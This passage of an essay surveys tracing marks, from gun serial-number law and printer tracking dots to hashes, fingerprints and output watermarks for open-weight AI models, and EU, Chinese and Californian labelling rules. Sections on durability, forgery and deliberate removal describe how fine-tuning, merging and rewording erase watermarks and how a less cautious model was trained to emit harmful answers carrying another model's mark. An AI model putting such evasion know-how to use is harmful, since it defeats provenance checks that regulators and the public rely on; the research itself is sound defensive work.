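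Because of these limits, ATF's staff must page through scanned books to find a sale by a closed shop, which is slower than searching by name or number. The FBI destroys records of approvals within a day, so it cannot later notice that one person bought a pistol at each of ten shops in a week, and each shop knows only its own sales. Everytown's *Repeal Restrictions on Gun Trace Data* says that keeping trace data secret protects corrupt dealers, and a coalition of 210 mayors called for repeal. Researchers outside government must rely largely on ATF's summaries, which is one reason the evidence on whether tracing reduces crime is thin.

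The shops' fear of lawsuits is a reason to restrict who sees the data, but a weak reason to keep it from researchers who would publish only totals. Congress could loosen the limit on researchers without creating a list of owners.

### Serial numbers and the Second Amendment

Since 2022, defendants have also argued that the Constitution protects guns without serial numbers. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the Supreme Court held that a judge must first ask whether the text of the Second Amendment covers what the person did. If it does, the government must show that its rule fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns.

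Randy Price's case was the first in which an appeals court considered the federal ban on guns with obliterated serial numbers under this test. Police had found such a handgun in his car during a traffic stop. A trial judge dismissed the charge, giving the example of a daughter who inherits her father's gun, knows he removed the serial number, and displays the gun in his memory. The full Fourth Circuit reversed the dismissal in *United States v. Randy Price* (2024). Judge James Wynn wrote for the majority that the Second Amendment protects only weapons in common use for lawful purposes. The majority found no good reason for a law-abiding person to want a gun with its serial number removed, and no evidence that many law-abiding people own one.

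Judge Julius Richardson dissented, arguing that a serial number does not change how a gun works and that guns without one are no more a separate class of weapon than tan guns are. The majority had also cited ATF's figure that fewer than 3 percent of traced guns had obliterated numbers. Richardson replied that a gun's rarity among criminals does not show that it is rare among everyone else. He was right about that statistic, but the majority's main point, that removing a serial number has no obvious use except to avoid a trace, does not depend on it.

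The Supreme Court declined to hear Price's appeal in 2025. Two more appeals courts have since upheld the ban, for different reasons. In *United States v. Gomez* (2025), the Second Circuit relied on the same fact that Richardson had used against the ban, that the serial number has no function. The court reasoned that a person who must own a numbered gun can therefore defend himself just as well. In February 2026, Gomez asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

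The Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Reyna* (January 2026), doubted that the text alone could settle the question and turned to history. It cited George Washington's order to stamp army equipment and an 1805 Massachusetts law that required inspectors to mark gun barrels and fined anyone who altered the mark. This reasoning may matter more for future mandates because the Seventh Circuit found a tradition of marking guns, while the other two courts defended a ban on removing serial numbers.

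The courts therefore agree on the result for obliterated serial numbers but not on the reason, and they are less settled on guns that never had a number. Colorado bans possession of guns without serial numbers, and a trial judge had treated the ban as a condition on sales. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit disagreed in *National Association for Gun Rights v. Polis*. The majority held that the law regulates possession however a person got the gun, and sent the case back (The Gazette, 2026). In *United States v. Deare*, the Fifth Circuit's November ruling on dealers' records, the government had conceded that the Second Amendment applies to commercial gun sales, so the record-keeping rules must now pass the historical test. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether people have a right to own AR-15-type rifles (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch*, 2026), and its decision may clarify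 what "common use" means.

### The dots on the page

Many colour printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page, which police can use to identify the printer. No legislature debated this marking. Hackaday's *In Future, Printer Documents You* (2024) dates the technology to Xerox and Canon machines of the mid-1980s, when the US government feared that colour copiers would make counterfeiting easy, and says it was publicly acknowledged only in 2004. *Tracking dots in printers* (O'Huiginn, 2016) describes some twenty governments and an entire industry cooperating without any public discussion.

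In October 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, decoded the dots printed by one range of Xerox printers by comparing test pages from its supporters. *Advocates crack printer identifier code* (2005) reports that the dots identified the printer and the date and time of printing. EFF warned that the government could use them to find people who print flyers criticising it. The Secret Service said it used the information only to investigate counterfeiting, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*.

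That assurance may have been true, but printer owners had no rule to cite if it was broken. Gun owners can cite a statute, and Gun Owners of America accuses ATF of breaking it. Most printer owners did not know about the dots for about twenty years. Secrecy probably helped the dots work, since a counterfeiter who knew of them could have looked for another machine. But it also meant that nobody set limits on their use, and it gave critics a reason to distrust later marks.

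### Speech, anonymity and AI marks

Marks on AI raise some of the same objections, but in the United States the relevant right is freedom of speech. The first concern is anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A mark that traced a political image to its maker would threaten that anonymity, much as EFF feared with printed flyers.

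Whether an AI mark does this depends on what it identifies. If a developer puts a mark in the weights of an open-weight model, every downloaded copy carries the same one. A detector that finds the mark in a text shows which model wrote it, but not which of perhaps millions of users ran the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers could instead give each customer a different mark and match it to a name in its account records. A developer of an open-weight model could approximate this only by marking each download separately and recording who took it, which would create the kind of list that gun owners fear.

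The two kinds of mark can overlap. If someone fine-tunes a model, marks the new version and shares it with three friends, a mark that names the model narrows the possible users to four people. Still, a law could require the first kind of mark and forbid the second, which would answer most of the anonymity objection but give the police a weaker lead.

The second concern is compelled disclosure. American courts let governments require businesses to state plain facts about what they sell, but they are more suspicious of rules that make speakers add a message to their own work. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election deepfakes, after earlier finding that its labelling rule for parody compelled speech. A hidden mark that only software can read interferes less with parody than a visible label does, so that ruling does not settle whether governments can require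 watermarks.

The third question is whether software, or a model's weights, counts as speech. A researcher who publishes weights shares results with other researchers, but the weights also make a machine do something, as states argue gun files do. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling against the publishers of those files favours regulators. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Neither court was considering a marking rule. Such a rule would be easier to defend than a ban, because a developer could still publish the weights once they carried the mark.

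## Marks in open-weight models: how they work and how long they last

A law could require developers to mark open-weight models, but the mark would be of little use if it disappeared as soon as someone fine-tuned the model. Whether a mark survives fine-tuning depends on what kind it is. Developers can sign the model file or publish its hash, a short code computed from the file. They can look for a model fingerprint, a feature of the weights or behaviour that shows which model it is or which one it descends from. The software that runs a model can attach metadata to the model's output. Developers can also train the weights to produce an output watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text or images.

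| Mark | What it shows | Who can read it | Effect of ordinary changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or hash | The file is exactly the one the developer released | Anyone | Any change breaks it |
| Fingerprint | The model is, or probably descends from, a known model | Someone with the weights, a secret prompt or training records | Some survive fine-tuning and merging, others do not |
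| Metadata | Which software or model made a file | Anyone with suitable software | None, but the user may run software that adds no metadata |
| Output watermark | The text or image probably came from the marked model or a relative | Whoever holds the key | Quantization does little, while fine-tuning and merging weaken it |

### Signed files and published hashes

Software computes a hash from every byte of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. If a developer publishes the hash of its model, a hospital that downloads a copy from another site can compute the copy's hash and compare the two. A digital signature also shows who released the file, because only the holder of the developer's private key could have made the signature. Anyone can run these checks, and an accidental match is too unlikely to matter.

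A hash check fails after any change to the file, however harmless. A quantized copy behaves much like the original but has a different hash, as does a copy trained to help with fraud. The mismatch doesn't show which kind of change was made or which model the file started as.

People who modify a model could sign each new version and name the one it came from, which would create a kind of custody record. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model in their model's description, but this is only the uploader's own claim. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) used that field to assemble its test collection of related models, so even research on tracing relies partly on what uploaders chose to declare. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the technology company Cisco and the firm VAIL, describes developers' disclosures about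 how they build models as incomplete and uneven.

### Metadata

A program that runs an image model can record the model's name and the date as metadata in each image file. Fine-tuning and merging do not affect this metadata, because the weights play no part in writing it. But whoever runs an open-weight model also chooses the program, and may unknowingly pick one that writes no metadata. The metadata can also be lost when a website re-saves the image or someone takes a screenshot, and text copied from one window to another usually loses its metadata. Metadata therefore works best for people who want to show where their images came from, although some recent laws require it.

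### Fingerprints

If someone changes a model, its hash no longer matches, but a fingerprint can still help. For example, a company that suspects a rival's chatbot runs on a modified copy of its model cannot see the rival's weights, but it can ask the chatbot questions.

The company may have trained its model before release to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. If so, it can send the prompt to the chatbot and see whether that reply comes back. Studies disagree about how long such fingerprints last. *DNF* (2026) put marked models through two more rounds of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples each. One older fingerprint, which used natural-sounding prompts, stopped working completely, while another, which used rare tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), still worked every time. But *KinGuard* (2026) found that a version of the rare-token method was unreliable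 after fine-tuning and quickly disappeared in merging. *ForgetMark* (2026) reports that its own fingerprint holds up well under merging but fades as fine-tuning continues. Each paper compares its own new method with older ones, so none is a neutral test.

Other fingerprints need no preparation, because training leaves traces in every model. *SELF* (2025) calculates a fingerprint from mathematical properties of the weights. In its test on Meta's Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, the fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's performance. This method needs the weights, so it suits a file on a hosting platform better than a chatbot on a company's website.

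*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model descends from a particular training run, using only the text the suspect generates and the developer's record of the order of the training examples. Developers shuffle the examples at random, and language models retain those from late in training better than those from early on. If the suspect's text fits the later examples better than the earlier ones, by more than chance would explain, the suspect probably descends from that run. *Stemma* (2026) instead reduces a model's answers to a fixed set of choices, so that differences in wording don't matter, and checks whether the suspect's choices match the source model's.

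Researchers also have to decide what counts as descent. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by further training or quantizing another model, and as unrelated if it was trained independently from scratch. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers is harder to classify. Chang and colleagues count formal distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, as descent, but not training on another model's output alone.

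Chang and colleagues' test on NVIDIA's Nemotron models shows how much a fingerprint can establish. NVIDIA built some of these models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own. For each one, the researchers listed the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models, once using a fingerprint of the model's weights and once using a fingerprint of its behaviour.

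| Documented origin of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the right order. But when models were compared by behaviour, even those built on NVIDIA's own weights had more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average, possibly because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate some of its training data. The averages for the first two groups are also close enough that a single model's score would be weak evidence of its ancestry. The study treats a fingerprint as evidence of lineage, not proof.

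### The green-list watermark

An output watermark marks what the model generates. The best-known design for text is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. To choose each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and samples from them. The watermark uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token. Adding 2, a common setting in experiments, multiplies the odds of choosing a green token over a red one by about 7.4.

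The lists change with each previous token, so no word is always a favourite and a reader is unlikely to notice the pattern. Someone with the key can recreate the lists, count the green tokens in a text, and calculate

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the share of green tokens expected in unmarked text. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is how much the count typically varies by chance.

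Suppose the lists each hold half the vocabulary, so g is 0.5, and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Unmarked text would contain about 100, so

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

An unmarked text would score that high only about once in 90,000 times. If fine-tuning weakens the pattern so that only 55 percent of tokens are green, a text of the same length has 110 green tokens, and z falls to 10 / 7.07, or about 1.4. About one unmarked text in 13 would score higher than that. At 55 percent, z equals 0.1 × √T, so a text needs about 1,600 tokens to reach a z of 4, compared with fewer than 200 at the original 65 percent.

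Detection generally requires nine times as much text if the surplus is cut to a third. A weakened watermark may therefore still be useful to a platform that can pool hundreds of posts from one account, provided the same model wrote them all, but it would be of little use to a teacher with a single short essay.

The watermark also depends on the model having several suitable tokens to choose from. If only one token can correctly complete a sum, the model will usually pick it whatever list it is on. Mathematical answers are therefore harder to mark than news stories.

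### Putting the pattern in the weights

Normally the program that runs the model adds the extra score, and users of an open-weight model can leave out that step. The developer therefore has to alter the weights so that an ordinary program produces the pattern.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used distillation to build a watermark into a model's weights. Llama 2 wrote 640,000 passages with a watermark switched on, and a copy of the model trained on those passages until it wrote the same way without a special program. In another version, the copy learned to match the marked model's probabilities for each next token. Both methods worked when the green list, the set of tokens the watermark favours, depended on one previous token. In the typical 200-token passage, the pattern was so strong that the chance of finding it in unmarked text was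 below one in a million. When the list depended on two previous tokens, the copy barely learned the pattern, and five times as much training only partly fixed this. A fixed green list is easier to learn, but also easier for outsiders to work out.

GaussMark, which Adam Block and two colleagues introduced in 2025, does not imitate marked text. The developer draws a set of small random numbers, which serve as the key, and adds them to some of the weights. To test a text, the developer calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely. This gives a direction of change, and the test compares it with the key:

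score = (key · direction) / (σ × length of direction)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ is the typical size of the random numbers. If the marked model wrote the text, the key and the direction tend to align, and the score is high. If the text is unrelated to the key, the score follows the standard bell curve exactly, so a threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts, whoever wrote them.

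Larger random numbers make the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) reduced this trade-off by starting with a weak GaussMark and then training the model further. The training rewarded text with a high detection score and penalised text that drifted from a high-quality reference, such as human writing. For Llama 2, this raised the share of 200-token news passages detected from 71 to 98 percent at a 1 percent false-positive rate, with almost no change in text quality.

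*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into token scores. The altered layer approximates a set of green lists and selects among them based on the meaning of the preceding text, so a reworded passage tends to lead to the same list. Unlike ordinary distillation, this doesn't require retraining the whole model.

OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original, unmarked weights private, because comparing them with the marked weights would reveal the mark. The same seems to be true of GaussMark, whose key is the difference between the two versions. These methods are therefore unsuitable for models whose unmarked weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues released marked versions of four popular open models, but these are best regarded as demonstrations, since anyone can still download the originals.

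### How long the watermark lasts

Gloaguen and colleagues reported the first broad durability test in February 2025. They marked Llama 2 in several ways, modified it as users commonly do, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages the detector flagged when it was set to wrongly flag 5 percent of unmarked text, so 5 percent would mean the watermark was no longer detectable.

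| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removing half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

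Quantization and the removal of weights did little damage to the watermark, because both techniques are designed to keep the smaller model's behaviour as close as possible to the original's. Fine-tuning on general web text nearly erased it. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which adjusts far fewer numbers, did less damage, and after 2,500 steps of it on mathematics the distilled green list was still at 99 percent.

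The figures for mathematics favour the watermark more than they appear to, because the test passages were news text, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that the watermark fades fastest in the kind of writing the fine-tuning covered. Bakshi and colleagues measured this in models they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, using a stricter false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Watermark | Detected in news text | Detected in answers to instructions |
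|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

Someone who fine-tunes a model to follow instructions will mostly use it for that, so the right-hand column is more realistic. OpenStamp did much better than the other two, although a simpler method that favours a fixed set of tokens did about as well on instructions. When Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on web text instead, every watermark weakened over 2,500 steps, but OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect.

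In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make the watermark itself more durable. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary text erodes a green list mainly because that text is full of red tokens, which the model learns to use again. Their method, OpenMark, estimates which small changes to the weights would erase the mark and trains the model to be less sensitive to them. It also trains the detector alongside the model, so that it is tuned to the pattern the model has actually learned.

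OpenMark lasted longer than earlier methods but still faded. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a marked version of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 on mathematics. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the detector recognised 99 percent of passages before fine-tuning, 70 percent after 300 steps and 37 percent after 1,500. The figures for the best earlier method were 48 percent after 300 steps and 23 percent after 1,500. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, OpenMark's figures fell to 43 and 17 percent. Fine-tuning on computer code gave similar results.

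Users often fine-tune for that long. In one of Scharff and colleagues' examples of ordinary practice, a model trains twice on about 58,000 German examples, 64 at a time, which takes about 1,800 steps. Steps vary in how many examples they use and how strongly they change the weights, and results vary between studies. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected the distilled green list in 75 percent of passages after 500 steps on mathematics, while Xue and colleagues found only 48 percent after 300 steps with a similar method on a newer model. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

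More training with the watermark helps it survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small model of an older design, GPT-2, on about nine billion tokens with the watermark present from the start. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, they detected 96 percent of its passages, compared with 66 percent for a model that had received the watermark in the usual way. On web text the gap was much smaller, at 79 percent compared with 73. Doing the same for a large model would be expensive, and nobody knows whether it would bring the same benefit.

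A developer could also try to add the mark after fine-tuning. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, found that distilling a watermark into a model tuned for mathematics ruined its mathematical ability. They instead calculated how marking had changed the base model's weights and made the same changes to the tuned model, which kept most of its ability. This could help a developer that publishes a family of models, but strangers who fine-tune a model have no reason to restore its mark.

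### Merging

Merging a marked model with an unmarked one weakens the watermark by averaging the two models' weights. If marking moved a weight from 0.80 to 0.82, an equal merge with the unmarked model moves it back to 0.81, which removes half the change. In a test by Scharff and colleagues, an equal merge reduced detection of GaussMark from about 89 percent to 34 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

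In July 2026 they published a way to prepare a watermarked model for merging. At each step of training, their method temporarily merges the model with its unmarked original in a random proportion, then adjusts the weights so that the merged version carries the watermark. The finished model's detection rate was 98 percent, about the same as for a model marked in the usual way. After a merge, detection was on average 25 percentage points higher than with the usual method, and up to 51 points higher. The extra training takes little computing. For a model with eight billion weights, training took about 48 hours on a single high-end chip, or the equivalent spread over several, instead of 16.

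A merge with the unmarked original is an unusually hard test, because a developer that wants its mark to last would not publish that original. Users normally merge models from the same family, so every parent would descend from the marked release. Scharff and colleagues also tested a merge of two marked copies, one fine-tuned in German and the other in mathematics. Fine-tuning alone cut detection from about 98 percent to between 15 and 25 percent in each copy's own subject, and to between 28 and 40 percent elsewhere. Merging the two copies then raised detection above that of either parent, which did not happen with the usual method. The two rounds of fine-tuning probably damaged the mark in different ways, and averaging cancelled part of the damage.

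The method does not protect against fine-tuning itself. Scharff and colleagues tested only two model designs and chains of two or three merges, while many models on Hugging Face have longer and more complicated histories. Still, the results are good evidence that developers can train a watermark to withstand a specific kind of change they know about in advance.

### Image models

The green-list idea also works for some image models, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens much as a language model builds a sentence. Xue and colleagues report detecting 90 percent of the images from one such model at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while a standard measure of image quality worsened by 4.6 percent. They did not test whether the mark survived changes to the model. This is a serious gap in the evidence because Casper and colleagues linked modified image models to synthetic child sexual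 abuse material. The results for text can't fill the gap, because many popular image models do not build pictures from tokens and people fine-tune them on quite different data than language models.

Another kind of mark is placed in training images. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) borrowed the term "taggant" from explosives for their paper *Data Taggants*. They made barely visible changes to about one in every thousand images in a public collection. An image classifier, a model that names what a picture shows, learns from those images to give particular labels to secret test pictures of random noise.

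The test needs only the classifier's answers. With 1,000 possible labels, a model that was not trained on the collection has a 1 percent chance of listing a picture's secret label among its top ten guesses. If the owner has ten secret pictures and the model lists the secret label for three of them, the chance of a coincidence is about one in 9,000. This mark shows that someone trained a model on the collection, but it does not identify images that a generator produces.

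### False positives

Even a small false-positive rate causes trouble when most texts are unmarked. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, and students wrote 100 of them with a marked model that someone had fine-tuned for 1,500 steps. With OpenMark's detection rate of 37 percent at 5 percent false positives, the detector would catch 37 of the 100. It would also flag

900 × 0.05 = 45

honest essays, so most of the accused students would be innocent. At the stricter setting it would catch 17 and wrongly flag nine. These are invented essays, but the detection rates are the measured ones, and the calculation flatters the detector by assuming that essays lose the mark no faster than the test passages did.

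The stated false-positive rate also has to be right. The GaussMark test guarantees it mathematically. Xue and colleagues set theirs by running the detector on human-written web text. With a target of 1 percent, their detector wrongly flagged 1.06 percent of new human-written texts and 1.28 percent of texts from the unmarked version of the same model, which is close enough for most purposes. OpenStamp has no mathematical guarantee. Its score compares how likely the marked and unmarked models are to produce a text, and the usual score of an unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A threshold that suits newspaper articles might therefore flag too many school essays.

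Only someone with the key or the private original weights can run most of these tests. Publishing the key would help everyone check texts, but it would also help people avoid or imitate the mark. If the developer keeps the key secret, a person accused based on the mark has to trust the developer's test or find a court that can examine it.

### Forged marks

A watermark can also appear in text that the marked model didn't write. Gu and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 that refuses harmful requests and trained a different, less cautious model on its watermarked answers to harmless questions. On a set of toxic questions, the original gave no harmful answers, while the second model gave them 71 percent of the time, and they carried the original's watermark. Unwatermarked text would show a pattern as strong as the one in a typical harmful answer only 0.2 percent of the time by chance. For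 200-token excerpts the figure was 4 percent, so the forgery was much more convincing in long answers.

They concluded that people should use watermarks only to judge whether a text came from AI, not to blame a particular model. That seems too strong if the aim is only to identify the model family. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, each of three marked models triggered its own detector about 91 or 92 percent of the time and the others' detectors at most 1.3 percent of the time, so accidental confusion between marks seems rare. These rates don't cover deliberate imitation, which matters most to a prosecutor or a regulator.

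Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery less important for open-weight models, because anyone can download the real model, remove its refusals and produce harmful text with a genuine watermark. The watermark then correctly identifies the model that wrote the text but does not show whether the model's developer was careless. Watermarks might also be copied unintentionally when someone trains a model on another model's answers, since Zhao and colleagues found that a model distilled from a marked one kept most of the mark's strength.

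### Deliberate removal

Most of the durability tests measure whether a mark survives when users are not trying to remove it. Someone who tries to remove it generally can, because the developer has no control over a downloaded copy. Developers can make removal harder by training the model to resist it, but no published watermark has yet been shown to withstand a determined and skilled user who will accept some loss of quality.

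Ordinary rewriting can weaken a mark even when the user isn't trying to remove it. When another model reworded passages marked with OpenMark, detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell to 32 percent. OpenStamp, which was designed to resist rewording, kept 91 percent detection on Llama 2 and 79 percent on Mistral, although a different model did the rewording than in the OpenMark test. About 85 percent of MarkTune passages were still detectable after being translated into French and back.

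## Laws that already ask for marks on AI: Europe, China and California

Europe, China and California already require marks on some of the content that AI systems produce. Their laws apply mainly to whoever offers a working system to the public, and none clearly requires a developer to build a mark into a model's weights. An open-weight developer often publishes only the weights, while someone else supplies the program that turns them into a chatbot or an image generator. The effect of these laws on open-weight AI therefore depends largely on which of the two must add the mark.

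### What Europe requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text to put a machine-readable mark in the output and make sure that people can detect the output as artificial. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether or not it charges. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems) as far as is technically feasible, with some allowance for cost.

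Europe requires only a detection mark on the content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, issued on 20 July 2026, tell providers not to process information about the content's creator for this purpose. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

The rule leaves out much of what people use language models for, including source code, translations, spelling corrections and very short outputs such as image captions. Summaries and thorough rewrites still need a mark.

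Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. A later law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Content made before 2 August needs no mark. The deadline also does not change copies that people already hold, so an image model downloaded in 2023 will still make unmarked pictures.

Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000.

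### Open systems and bare weights

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from most of its rules, but not from Article 50. An open-source image generator that people can install and use must therefore mark its images. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, someone who releases only a model, a dataset or a tool for others to build into a system has no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages marking at that level too.

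If a French laboratory publishes the weights of an image model and a German company builds a design app on them, the company is the provider and must mark the images the app makes. The company may rely on a suitable watermark that the laboratory has already built into the weights, but remains responsible for the result. The laboratory must mark images only if it also offers a system of its own.

The gap is largest for users who don't need an app. A person with the weights and a short script can generate pictures at home, and if the pictures are unmarked, the laboratory has broken no marking rule. The Act has a separate duty to label deepfakes, but it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, and under the Guidelines this exemption covers deepfakes that a private person posts on social media. An unmarked, unlabelled fake could therefore reach the public without any clear breach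 of Article 50, though it might well break other laws.

Even the provider of a complete open system may be able to justify a weak mark. Under the Guidelines, a provider need not use a technique that nobody has yet developed or put on the market, and the "state of the art" does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. The most durable watermarks for open weights come from recent research papers, and even those weaken with fine-tuning, so a provider could reasonably argue that the law does not yet require them. It could not use its own lack of money or skill as a reason, because the Commission defines feasibility objectively.

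### How the Code of Practice changed

The European Commission had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that their marks are good enough. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not guarantee it.

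In December 2025, the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed firm duties for signatories that publish models, including a duty for developers of open-weight models to encode a mark in the weights during training. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, has no such duty. It only encourages model providers to add watermarks, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

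| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight releases | Mark built into the weights required | No separate duty |
| Models supplied to other companies | Marking required before release | Marking encouraged |
| Detector for a model's output | Required before release | Encouraged |
| Users who remove marks | Terms or documentation must forbid it | For open licences, a note on good practice is enough |

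In March, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explained that the parts of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act had been made voluntary. Article 50 of the Act covers systems, so a code meant to help companies comply with it could hardly impose duties on models. If that was the reason for the change, the EU would have to amend the Act to bring back the duty on models, even if watermarks improved.

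The first draft's glossary had also described the security of a mark in a downloadable model as "inherently limited", because the key has to be shipped with the model, at least implicitly. The experts proposed the duty anyway, presumably because a mark that a skilled user can remove would still help companies that build apps on the model and want to comply.

The last row of the table concerns a conflict that later became a public dispute in California. Open-source licences generally let people change software as they like, so a licence that forbade removing marks would not be an ordinary open licence. The final Code avoids this conflict by letting developers who use open licences describe preserving metadata as good practice in their documentation.

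### Two layers, and 200 tokens

The final Code generally requires two marks on images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. One is digitally signed metadata that records that AI made or altered the content. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which serves as a backup in case the metadata is lost.

Free-form text, such as an answer copied from a chatbot, cannot carry metadata, so one layer of marking is enough. Providers must watermark it if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are less reliable at this length than in very long text. They therefore let providers restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until more reliable methods are available.

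Several of the durability tests also used 200-token passages, and detectors often missed the mark in them after fine-tuning. The Code requires providers to test whether marks survive deliberate attacks and common changes, including paraphrasing, translation and cropping. Its list of common changes covers changes to the content but omits fine-tuning and merging, which change the model. A provider could pass every test on that list with a watermark that would not survive a few hundred steps of further training.

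Signed metadata raises a different problem for software that runs on a user's own computer. The private key that signs each image has to be on that computer, where a skilled user may be able to copy it. The user could then label a genuine photograph as AI-generated with a valid-looking signature. The Code excuses providers from the usual rules on protecting keys where the setting makes protection impossible, and gives local use as its example. Open systems can therefore comply, but their signatures are weaker evidence than those of a company that signs images on its own servers.

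Providers must also supply a detector free of charge, though those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. By 2 February 2027 they must adopt a way to make their watermark detectors work together, such as a public marker in the content that shows which company's detector to use. Otherwise, a newspaper checking one picture might have to try the detector of every company that makes an image generator.

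### China's labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Europe's rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with three other agencies. Online services must put a visible label on AI content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label is an identification mark, because it contains the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

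The Chinese rules also require a custody record in one case. If a user asks for content without the visible label, the service can provide it once the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep information about that user for at least six months. Neither the European nor the Californian rule requires a similar record.

The effect on open models seems limited because the duties fall on services. A company in Shanghai that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model must label its output. The developer that published the weights probably has no labelling duty for the publication alone, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI exclude developers that do not offer a service to the public in China. Even a developer that labels everything in its own app can publish weights that carry no mark. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models,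 and people elsewhere can download them without the marks that Chinese users see.

App stores in China must ask whether a new app generates content with AI and check its labelling. California will also use distributors to enforce its rule from January 2027, but its check will extend to model weights.

### California's Act

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) covered companies whose generative AI systems had over a million monthly users. It required them to provide a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and embed a latent disclosure, meaning machine-readable data about the content's origin. A second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), delayed the Act and added duties for large platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and recorders. The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Europe's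 rule.

The third law, SB 1000, followed less than two months later. It took effect on 30 September 2026 and made two large changes (CalMatters, 2026). It removed the option of a visible label, because legislators thought that conflicting visible and hidden information would damage trust in both. It also removed the million-user threshold.

| Who | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of generative AI systems | Latent disclosure and free verification tool | 2 August 2026 for the largest, 30 September 2026 for all |
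| Large online platforms | Detect provenance data and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |
| Hosting platforms | Not knowingly offer systems that place no disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
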